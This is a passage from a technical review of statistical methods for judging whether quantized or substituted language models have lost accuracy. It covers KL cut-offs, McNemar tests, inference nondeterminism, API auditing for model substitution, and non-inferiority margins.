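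A good calibration point therefore needs a loss well above the noise. A 6-bit copy would lose too little. The paper lists a KL of 0.0017 nats for a 6-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which at a slope of 1.20 would mean a loss of only 0.2 percent.

KL can also be hard to measure for such close copies. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, understated the mean KL of two 8-bit copies by 19.0 and 4.4 percent. Any such error carries over into the cut-off. At 4 bits, test settings may matter more. Helcig and colleagues list both 0.0277 and 0.0369 nats, which is a third higher, for what appears to be the same kind of 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B.

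The cut-offs in the table are also specific to KL calculated over only the ten tokens to which the original gives the highest probability at each position, whereas llama.cpp uses the whole vocabulary.

### Is the relationship a straight line?

The authors say the relationship is "reliably" linear for copies close to the original, across six model families and five kinds of task. They write that with stronger compression, it curves and depends on the task.

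Their main evidence comes from models with random noise added to the weights, not from quantized copies. They scaled the noise to resemble quantization error, increased it step by step, and measured KL and accuracy at each level. Larger models tolerated more divergence. As the noise increased, accuracy fell early on mathematics and programming and held up best on finding a fact in a long text. The slope for an average of several benchmarks therefore depends on which ones the user includes.

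The slope can also depend heavily on a single benchmark. On one version of MMLU, Qwen3-8B scored 71.23 and its plain 4-bit copy, the sort the authors suggest for calibration, scored 60.01. The copy lost at most 1.6 points on each of the other six benchmarks, so the slope would be much smaller without that version of MMLU.

The noise experiments don't quite show a straight line either. The paper reports that every model kept its original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01 nats, and lost accuracy only above that. If so, the curve is flat at first, and a straight line from zero overstates how much accuracy is lost by copies close to the original. The cut-off of 0.008 nats for Llama-3.1-8B would then be too strict, rejecting some good copies but not letting bad ones through.

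Some theory supports the straight line, though it concerns perplexity. Tseng and colleagues explain that KL is at its minimum when the copy is identical to the original, so for small changes it grows with the square of the error in the weights. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) links the increase in perplexity to the squared error in each layer. If both grow with the squared error, KL and the increase in perplexity should be roughly proportional.

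*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that this theorem applies only to small errors and assumes that training has reached an optimum. Tseng and colleagues note that language models are almost never trained that far. Neither result covers the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly.

Benchmark answers might well follow a different curve. Felicio shows that, for small random disturbances, the token flip rate grows in proportion to the disturbance. KL grows with the square of the disturbance, so cutting KL to a quarter would only halve the flips. If a constant share of flips led to lost answers, the number of lost answers would grow with the square root of KL.

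The two QTIP copies of Llama-3.1-8B fit this curve somewhat better than a straight line. Between 4 and 3 bits, KL tripled but the loss doubled, from 2.06 to 4.00 percent. A square-root curve through the 4-bit point would put the cut-off at about 0.004 nats, half the straight-line value. If that curve is right, using the straight-line cut-off would mean accepting copies that lose more than 1 percent. Two copies aren't enough to decide between the curves, especially with noise of half a point. For this model, the cut-off might be 0.004, 0.008 or more than 0.01 nats, depending on an assumption that the published figures can't settle.

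A lower KL doesn't guarantee a better score when copies are far from the original. In *SHq*, Helcig and colleagues compared 2-bit copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that differed only in the set of values available for storing weights. The copy with the lowest KL, 0.208 nats, scored 1.2 to 1.3 points below two copies with 0.224 and 0.241 nats, a statistically significant difference. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL is also of little use for ranking copies by score when they are close to the original.

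The calibration copy therefore has to be far enough from the original for its loss to be distinguishable from noise, and close enough for the straight line to hold. For Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits may meet both conditions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the loss at 4 bits is too small to measure, and the authors warn against using 3 bits. Benchmarking several copies of the same model would show the shape of the curve and reduce the influence of any one noisy score, but it would require many of the benchmark runs that single-point calibration is meant to avoid.

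## The case for a significance test instead of a cut-off

A calibrated cut-off depends on benchmark scores, and the noise in those scores can be as large as the loss a user wants to rule out. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) therefore test whether a copy scores worse than the original by more than chance would explain, rather than setting a limit on lost accuracy or answer flips.

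They argue that no fixed limit can hold across models and benchmarks, because the result depends on which questions a benchmark contains. If 50 of 1,000 answers flip, the flip rate is 5 percent. Removing 500 questions on which the two models always get the same result raises the rate to 10 percent and doubles any loss of accuracy, although neither model has changed.

The paper reports this effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. In ten runs with some random sampling, Llama 3.1 8B got 5,604 of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. Dropping questions of this kind nearly halved the benchmark and raised the flip rate of one compressed version from 15.5 to 24.4 percent.

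### Counting only the disagreements

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the original form of the test in 1947, for comparing two percentages from the same sample. Here, both models answer the same questions, and each question falls into one of four groups. The counts below are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a replacement that has the same weights but stores its key-value cache and computes attention in FP8, an 8-bit number format.

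| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement right | 9,487 | 1,042 |
| Replacement wrong | 1,241 | 13,512 |

The reference model answers 9,487 + 1,241 of the 25,282 questions correctly, or 42.43 percent, and the replacement 41.65 percent. The 9,487 questions that both get right cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, and the 13,512 that both get wrong count towards neither. Only the flips are left:

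loss = (1,241 − 1,042) / 25,282 = 199 / 25,282 ≈ 0.79 percentage points

Write b for the number of questions that only the reference model gets right, and c for the number that only the replacement gets right. If the models are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. This is the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair tosses would produce at least b losses:

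p = P( Binomial(b + c, ½) ≥ b )

This is the *exact one-sided McNemar test*. It is exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than McNemar's approximation, and one-sided because it checks only for losses. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) uses the same test in the other direction, to show that a new method answers more questions correctly than an older one.

The significance test also accounts for ordinary variation between runs. If an unchanged model runs twice, neither run has an advantage, so gains and losses are equal on average. The evaluator doesn't need to know how many answers will change between runs.

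With the FP8 cache there were 1,241 + 1,042 = 2,283 flips. A fair coin would give 1,141.5 losses on average, with a standard deviation of √2,283 / 2 ≈ 23.9. The actual number is 99.5 higher:

z = 99.5 / 23.9 ≈ 4.2

The exact p-value is 0.000017, or about 1 in 59,000, so chance is a very poor explanation for the 199 extra losses.

Evaluators often combine the two models' standard errors instead, as if the models had answered separate sets of questions. For these scores, that method gives a standard error of 0.44 points for the difference. The loss would then be only 1.8 standard errors, and a loss that large would occur by chance about once in 27 tries.

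But the two scores aren't independent. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both of them, and this shared bad luck disappears from the difference. If the replacement were a perfect copy that always gave the same answers, the difference would be zero on any set of questions, yet the formula for independent scores would still give an error of 0.44 points. For two equally accurate models, the correct formula depends on the flip rate:

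standard error = √( flip rate / number of questions ) = √( 0.0903 / 25,282 ) ≈ 0.19 percentage points

### Results on six benchmarks

The 25,282 questions come from six benchmarks, whose subjects include mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge. The benchmarks range in size from 541 questions to 12,032 (MMLU-Pro), so Kübler and colleagues combine them in three ways. The pooled test treats all the questions as one benchmark. The "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to check how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong on at least one of the six. Fisher's method is a standard way to combine the p-values of the separate benchmarks. The researchers count a loss as significant if any of the three p-values is below 5 percent. Using three tests produces more false alarms than using one, but the false-alarm rate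 can't exceed 15 percent.

The first comparisons used the unchanged 8B model. Running the same command again flipped 1.3 percent of the answers. Using one graphics card instead of eight flipped 2.4 percent, and using an older type of card or different serving software flipped 2.7 to 2.8 percent. All four runs scored slightly higher than the original run, and none of the tests found a loss.

Of the 331 flips in the simple rerun, 328 were on the mathematics benchmark, where the model writes out its working. On that benchmark, 6.6 percent of the answers flipped, so a limit of 5 percent would have rejected an unchanged model.

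The researchers knew of no explicit rule for deciding when a copy has degraded, so they compared their tests with two figures that Dutta and colleagues used in describing their results, a loss of more than 2 percent and flips of 5 percent or more. None of the copies in the table below has a loss of more than 2 percent, so a user who relied on that figure would accept them all.

| Copy | Change in score, points | Answer flips | Flips of 5% or more? | Significant loss? |
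|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 weights | +0.04 | 8.7% | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 weights (dynamic version) | −0.05 | 7.6% | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights and intermediate values | −0.02 | 7.5% | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights only | −0.11 | 4.5% | No | Yes |
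| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit weights and intermediate values | −0.61 | 4.2% | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FP8 cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FP8 weights (dynamic version) | −0.20 | 3.2% | No | No |

The 5 percent mark rejects five of the six copies of the 8B model, three of which show no significant loss. It accepts all three copies of the 70B model, two of which do. The larger model changes fewer answers under the same treatment, so the same mark is strict for one model and lenient for the other. (The table omits a 4-bit copy of the 70B model that any method would catch. Its score fell from 57 to 18 percent, apparently because of a bug in the serving software.)

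The two FP8 versions of the 8B model are the clearest case for the test. Their flip rates are almost the same, so a limit on flip rate can't distinguish them, but FP8 weights produced 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains, while the FP8 cache produced 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. A limit on lost accuracy could distinguish them only if it were well under 1 point, and an unchanged model's accuracy can move by more than half a point on the smallest benchmarks.

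The table's result for the 8B copy with 8-bit weights only looks doubtful, because this is the mildest of the six changes and has the fewest flips. The pooled test found no loss (p = 0.21), but the other two tests did. The strongest evidence came from a science benchmark on which the copy lost 17 answers and gained 4. This may be a real weakness or a false alarm. If all six copies of the 8B model were harmless and their results independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about a quarter at a 5 percent error rate, and higher at the rate this combination of tests allows. Anyone who screens many copies needs a stricter level than 5 percent, and the authors don't recommend 5 percent for general use.

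### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

An unchanged model's output can vary even under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. As with a change of serving software, the variation begins with rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 equals 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) equals 1010.

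Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change from run to run. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the usual cause is that a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics card finish their work at unpredictable times, but the routines that language models normally use produce exactly the same output when given exactly the same input, which includes the other requests in the batch.

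*LLM-42* (2026) describes how batch size affects the arithmetic. The routines divide up the work in whichever way is fastest for the size of the input. For a small batch, a routine may split one long sum among several cores and then add their partial totals, while for a large batch each core may do whole sums alone. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

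Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to *batch-invariant kernels*, routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. These kernels were slower. In a separate test, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

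The size of the disturbance depends on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format many models run in, the top token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions. In float16, which is also 16-bit but represents these numbers more finely, it changed at 45. In 32-bit arithmetic, it never changed. The changes happen at near-ties, as in Wu and Xu's experiments. In another float16 run, all 62 changes were at positions where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart.

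Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the disturbance from batching can disappear at certain text lengths. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8, it changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of all positions. An evaluator who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same scores for the same text.

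Small disturbances matter more in long answers because there are more chances for a token to change. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. For a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations in bfloat16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic. That test has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point, although the wording of more than 90 percent of the answers diverged at some point.

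Techniques that should leave the output unchanged can alter it for the same reason. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports that speculative decoding, which is mathematically equivalent to ordinary decoding, gave different greedy text for 61 of 100 prompts. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models chose numbers on two machines with different hardware, software and number formats. Under greedy decoding, the choices matched in 93.6 percent of 125 conditions.

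Most changes in wording don't affect whether an answer is right. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) tested a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks. Restarting the unchanged model altered 24.6 percent of the texts but flipped only 1.4 percent of the graded answers. Sending the same questions in a different order flipped 1.7 percent.

These rates are close to Kübler and colleagues' figures, but the amount of variation isn't constant. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that repeated greedy runs disagreed on correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a relaunched Llama model gave matching results on 385 of 388 items in one experiment and on all 11,900 in another.

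### Flips without a loss

A significance test on accuracy can miss a change that some users care about. FP8 weights flipped 8.7 percent of the 8B model's answers, at least three times as many as any change of software or hardware did. The FP8 copy is acceptable to a user who needs the same score but not the same answers.

Kübler and colleagues reply that there is "no principled way" to test for flips, because flips occur even when nobody has changed the model. The null hypothesis for accuracy is always one half, but for flips it would have to be a rate that varies with the hardware, the software and the questions.

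Rane's experiments suggest two ways around this problem. One is to remove the variation. With batch-invariant kernels, the unchanged model reproduced its own text on every question after restarts and reordering. It also did so with seven speed-up features that should not affect the output, including speculative decoding. An FP8 cache still flipped 3.9 percent of the graded answers, and because the unchanged model now flipped none, all of those flips came from the cache. In these experiments, the kernels slowed the model by only about 4 percent.

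The alternative to a cut-off is to measure the flip rate between runs of the original model and test whether the replacement exceeds it. A single rerun isn't enough. Any two of Rane's three restarts of the unchanged model differed on 25 to 62 questions. When Rane used the two most similar restarts as the standard, the third failed the test, although it was the same model. Rane therefore recommends at least three runs of the reference model, with the questions in different orders.

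In Rane's ordinary runs, the FP8 cache showed no sign of the accuracy loss that Kübler and colleagues found. Compared with one run of the reference model, it turned 61 right answers wrong and 63 wrong answers right. This is weak evidence of safety, because 124 flips are too few to detect a small loss reliably. In the Llama case, 54.4 percent of the flips were from right to wrong. If the same were true of Rane's model, a one-sided test on 124 flips would detect the imbalance only about a quarter of the time.

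### Trivial losses and serious losses

The main objection to significance tests is that the result depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the loss. Even a trivial loss becomes significant with enough questions, and a serious one can pass if there are too few. The table applies Kübler and colleagues' formula for the power of their test to a copy with a flip rate of 9 percent, like the 8B model with the FP8 cache.

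| Number of questions | Smallest measured loss that is significant | Chance of detecting a true loss of 0.1 points | Chance of detecting a true loss of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6% | 44% |
| 25,282 | 0.3 points | 13% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 95% | Almost 100% |

A copy that truly loses 2 points is more likely to pass than fail a significance test with 500 questions. With a million questions, the test would reject nearly every copy that loses a tenth of a point, which few users would notice. A publisher who wanted a copy to pass could therefore test it on fewer questions.

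Kübler and colleagues accept much of this. They write that nothing special happens at the 5 percent level, and that a copy that barely passes may still be slightly worse than the original. They also say that a copy with a significant loss can be worth using if it is fast or cheap enough. In their view, the test gives a clear answer when a change must not reduce accuracy at all, as when a developer checks new serving software for bugs. For other purposes, they report the estimated loss and its standard error along with the p-values.

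Planning a large enough test is difficult because the number of questions needed depends on the flip rate, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. By the paper's formula, a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 points would require about 244,000 questions at a flip rate of 9 percent, nearly ten times as many as the paper's six benchmarks contain. At the 4.2 percent flip rate of the 70B model with the FP8 cache, it would require about 113,000.

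They suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, which saves computation but doesn't add evidence. On MMLU-Pro, their shortened benchmark kept 86 percent of the flips for the 4-bit copy of the 8B model and 89 percent for the FP8 cache.

Asking the same questions again and counting each repeat as a new question doesn't help either. If greedy decoding gave the same answers every time, ten repeats would multiply b and c by ten and shrink the p-value without adding any information. For models that sample their answers, the paper instead averages the repeated scores for each question. It then compares the difference between the models with the differences produced by randomly swapping the two models' scores within each question.

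The estimated loss and its standard error are often more useful than knowing whether the loss is significant. For the 70B model with the FP8 cache, the loss was 0.29 points with a standard error of 0.14, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.6 points. This loss is statistically significant, but a user who had agreed in advance to accept a loss of 1 point would have good reason to use the copy. A non-significant result on 500 questions would not be enough to justify the switch for the same user.

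## The case for a cut-off set by the ordinary variation of a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model usually reach it through an API that returns text, sometimes with the log-probabilities of a few tokens. They can't calculate KL divergence over the whole vocabulary from that, and they can't install batch-invariant kernels on the provider's servers. Several research groups therefore measure how much the outputs of unchanged deployments vary, and set the cut-off at a level that this variation rarely exceeds.

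A cut-off set by ordinary variation has an expected rate of false alarms, which a cut-off of 0.1 nats lacks. That rate depends on what counts as ordinary variation, which could mean random differences between samples from one model, changes in one service over time, or differences between providers who all serve the model honestly.

### Sampling variation

The later methods build on a test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a reference, such as the original weights on the auditor's own machine. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution, so that for every prompt, each possible answer is as likely from the provider as from the reference.

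A few samples can't reveal the probability of every possible answer, because two 50-token answers rarely match in full. The test instead counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Write s(A, B) for the average count when one answer comes from set A and the other from set B. The test statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is

MMD = s(reference, reference) + s(provider, provider) − 2 · s(reference, provider)

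If both sets come from the same distribution, answers match across the sets as often as within them, and MMD is about zero. In the capital of Australia example, two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.54, two from the replacement with probability 0.38, and one from each with probability 0.43, so MMD is 0.54 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.06.

With a limited number of answers, the estimate is rarely exactly zero even for identical models. The auditor finds the cut-off by simulation:

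1. Draw two sets of answers, both from the reference model.
2. Calculate the MMD between them.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Set the cut-off at the value that only 5 percent of the results exceed.

An auditor who can't draw so many reference answers can pool the two real sets, split the pool at random many times, and use the resulting MMDs instead. This version may miss more changes.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on quantized models and on models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the median detection rate was 77.4 percent, but the rate varied a lot between models. The test always detected 8-bit quantization in Llama 3 70B, but detected it in Llama 3.1 8B only 8 percent of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 *endpoints*, each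 one model at one provider, and 11 failed.

This cut-off allows only for random variation in sampling, so the test, like other significance tests, flags even trivial differences if the sample is large enough. The researchers made one allowance for legitimate differences by failing an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the original.

A change of hardware alone may raise the false-alarm rate. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran three unchanged models on two types of graphics card. The MMD test, set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, detected a difference in 8 to 14 percent of trials. Their own test, which compares how unlikely the answers are under the reference model, detected one in 6 to 9 percent.

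### A hosted model's own history

A customer who only wants to know whether a hosted model has changed can compare the model's new outputs with its past ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They received log-probabilities from 23 percent of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers.

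These values fluctuate from request to request, so the method averages them over several requests before and after a possible change:

S = average over tokens of | mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after |

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher value than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

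| Method | AUC | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The saving is very large, but the gain in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944).

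Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next 24, and raised an alarm if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, calculated over 100 comparisons. They flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

The researchers chose these numbers "given the absence of ground truth", since they didn't know when the models had changed. The first condition is meant to prevent false alarms on endpoints that fluctuate a lot, and the second to filter out small shifts. The paper doesn't derive either number or estimate how often the rule is wrong.

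A limit of 12 standard deviations could still produce many false alarms, because S may not follow a normal distribution. The endpoints add up to 42.8 years of monitoring, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. If S were normal, a limit of 5 standard deviations would probably produce no false alarms over that period. For an arbitrary distribution, as many as 1 value in 145 can lie at least 12 standard deviations above the mean, which would allow about 2,600 false alarms.

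The standard deviation is a rough estimate. Each comparison uses two days of responses, so 100 successive comparisons cover about six days and include only three that share no data. A large multiplier is therefore a reasonable precaution, but 8 or 20 might have been just as reasonable.

At the limit of 1.0, the log-probabilities have moved by an average of 1 nat, a change in probability by a factor of about 2.7. In the capital of Australia example, S is only 0.48, so a fall in the probability of "Canberra" from 70 to 50 percent would not raise an alarm. But S weights every token on the list equally, so large relative changes in tokens that the model almost never picks could raise an alarm on their own.

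The AUC of 0.915 doesn't help justify the rule, because it summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. The researchers also asked some providers about the earlier alarms, but this didn't settle whether the rule is justified. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) give a clearer rationale for their cut-off in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a second paper from largely the same group. They use only the returned text and look for short prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that its answers vary even at a temperature of zero. A small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token. The total variation between an even split and a single token is 0.5, which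 they use as the cut-off. To exclude brief fluctuations, they count a change only if the average stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more.

This rule flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. For one of them, a public changelog confirmed that the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. So the rule can find real changes, but one confirmation is little evidence of how many of the other seven flags were false alarms.

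### Honest providers with different settings

A customer can't use a provider's past outputs to check whether it was serving the advertised model in the first place. The auditor has to compare the provider's outputs with the original model's, and honest providers don't all run a model the same way. They may choose different temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens, penalize repetition, or add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), all of which change the text. If the cut-off is based on a single configuration, an honest provider can fail for using another.

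*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its test on a pool of legitimate configurations. The test is meant to detect providers that answer some requests with a cheaper model. It needs only text from the provider, but the auditor must have the weights of the advertised model.

The auditor runs each returned answer through the advertised model with teacher forcing. A token's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Each answer gets a score that compares its total surprisal with the expected total:

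z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √( Σ variance of surprisal )

A score near 0 means the answer is typical of the advertised model, while a score above 3 means it is very unusual. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the batch's average score is closest to 0. This step removes much of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. Answers from another model tend to stand out individually at any temperature, so the test statistic is the number of answers that still score above 3.

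The cut-off takes three steps:

1. Generate answers from the advertised model under each of 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and weight precisions.
2. For each configuration, simulate 2,000 honest audits of 200 answers and find the count that only 5 percent of them exceed.
3. Use the largest of these counts.

This keeps false alarms to about 5 percent or less for every configuration in the pool. Mei and colleagues then checked whether it also worked for real providers, whose settings they didn't know, by auditing 26 endpoints that they judged to be honest. They set 10 percent as the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The last column of the table shows how often the test detected a provider that took 10 percent of its answers from one closely related model.

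| Advertised model | Answers | Cut-off, out of 200 | Highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 30 tokens | 7 | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 400 tokens | 5 | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Up to 30 tokens | 8 | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Up to 400 tokens | 5 | 6.9% | 100% |

The alarm rate stayed below 10 percent on all 26 endpoints. This is the best evidence so far that a cut-off calibrated in the laboratory can work on real services, but the researchers classified the endpoints from the providers' own descriptions and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. If an endpoint was secretly serving another model, its low alarm rate would be a missed detection.

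The result also depends on which configurations are in the pool. Without the five that penalize repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9 percent of audits with short answers. The researchers knew to include penalties partly because they had already found one at that endpoint. A provider that uses a setting nobody thought to include could still fail the test.

A larger pool also makes real changes harder to detect, because the least typical honest configuration sets the cut-off for all of them. When the researchers calibrated versions of the MMD test and Zhu and colleagues' test on the same pool, neither detected the 10 percent substitution in short answers at all. (They adapted both rival tests themselves, so this is not an independent comparison.)

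The pool includes quantized weights, so the test deliberately tolerates some quantization. That suits a customer who only wants the advertised model in some form, but not one who is paying for the 16-bit original. Deciding which configurations are legitimate means deciding what customers should have to accept, and this has to happen before any calibration.

### A tolerance for one kind of behaviour

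An auditor can also avoid alarms about unimportant differences by testing only a behaviour that matters to them. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents such a test. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' score distributions is no greater than a tolerance, ε.

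The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and sends each prompt to both models, which gives two scores, b and b′. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how they will differ. After each prompt, the auditor's wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The auditor reports a change if the wealth reaches 20 dollars. If the true distance is within the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee covers the whole series, so the auditor can check the result after every prompt and stop at any time. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level, repeated every hour on new data, would soon give a false alarm.

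Suppose the bets earn a steady 3 percent per prompt before the division by exp(ε). The wealth passes 20 dollars after 102 prompts with no tolerance, and after 117 with a tolerance of 0.0038. If the bets earn only 0.3 percent, the same tolerance turns the gain into a loss, so a trivial difference won't produce an alarm just because the auditor runs more prompts.

Richter and colleagues based their tolerance of 0.0038 on ordinary variation, using the distance between the toxicity scores of Llama 3 8B under two sampling settings. With this tolerance, the test consistently detected five versions of the model that had become more toxic after the researchers trained them further on unrelated tasks. For translation, they set the tolerance at 0.0072, the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt.

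The translation test compared Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and detected a difference in nearly all runs after 100 samples. Aya-23-8B translated much better, with an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 0.297, compared with 0.168 for Llama. An auditor would still have to look at the scores to learn whether the difference was an improvement or a decline.

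### Alarms and harm

The best argument for using a hosted model's ordinary variation as the cut-off is that customers already tolerate it. If they accept the differences between one day and the next, they have little reason to reject a replacement that differs no more than that. This is a much weaker argument for rejecting a replacement that differs more.

Zhu and colleagues found an extreme example when they audited a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face. The MMD test detected a difference in every trial because a space was missing at the start of each answer, which put every later character one position out of line. After the researchers restored the space, the test detected a difference in 21 percent of trials.

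Larger differences are only loosely associated with larger changes in performance. Gao and colleagues found that MMD accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming benchmark (R² = 0.392). In several cases MMD was high but accuracy was similar, often because both versions failed nearly every problem, but in different ways.

A replacement that stays within ordinary variation isn't necessarily harmless, because that variation can be large. On the mathematics test where Yuan and colleagues found large differences between hardware configurations, a replacement whose true score was 9 points lower would be hard to distinguish from the original. Similarly, under the 12-standard-deviation rule, a change that raises an alarm on a steady endpoint may go unnoticed on an erratic one, even if it affects customers equally.

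These tests are therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for deciding whether to accept a replacement. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using log-probability tracking this way, as a cheap, constant check that prompts a more thorough evaluation when something changes. The endpoints they monitored averaged 0.86 alarms a year. At the prices in their comparison, a test with the 100 algebra questions costs about 75 cents, so a customer could afford to follow up every alarm, although so few questions would reveal only a large loss.

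## The case for a margin set by what the model is used for

A customer who learns that a model has changed still has to decide whether the change matters. Under the last of the five approaches, that depends only on the consequences of the changed output. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019) write in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* that giving up 1 percent of accuracy to halve the cost makes sense for identifying photos of cats, but much less sense for detecting pedestrians.

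### From costs to a margin

In simple cases, a user can calculate the margin. Suppose a company's model answers 100,000 customer questions a month, and each wrong answer costs 2 dollars of staff time to put right. A quantized copy would save 1,500 dollars a month in computing. The copy is worth using if it adds fewer than 750 wrong answers, or 0.75 percent of all questions:

margin = saving / (number of questions × cost of an error) = 1,500 / (100,000 × 2) = 0.75 percentage points

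If each error cost 200 dollars, the margin would be 0.0075 points. The calculation doesn't use KL divergence, and answer flips matter only if they make the score worse. A company whose customers complain about inconsistent answers could also add a cost for flips.

The company has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to use a copy that lost 0.9 points could declare that a 1-point loss was acceptable.

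### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Even if the measured loss is below the margin, the true loss may be above it. A *non-inferiority test* takes this uncertainty into account. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper or safer treatment isn't much less effective than the standard one.

McNemar's test assumes no loss unless the data show one. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to show that it is smaller. The replacement passes if

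measured loss + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. A replacement whose true loss equals the margin has about a 5 percent chance of passing, and one with a larger loss has a smaller chance.

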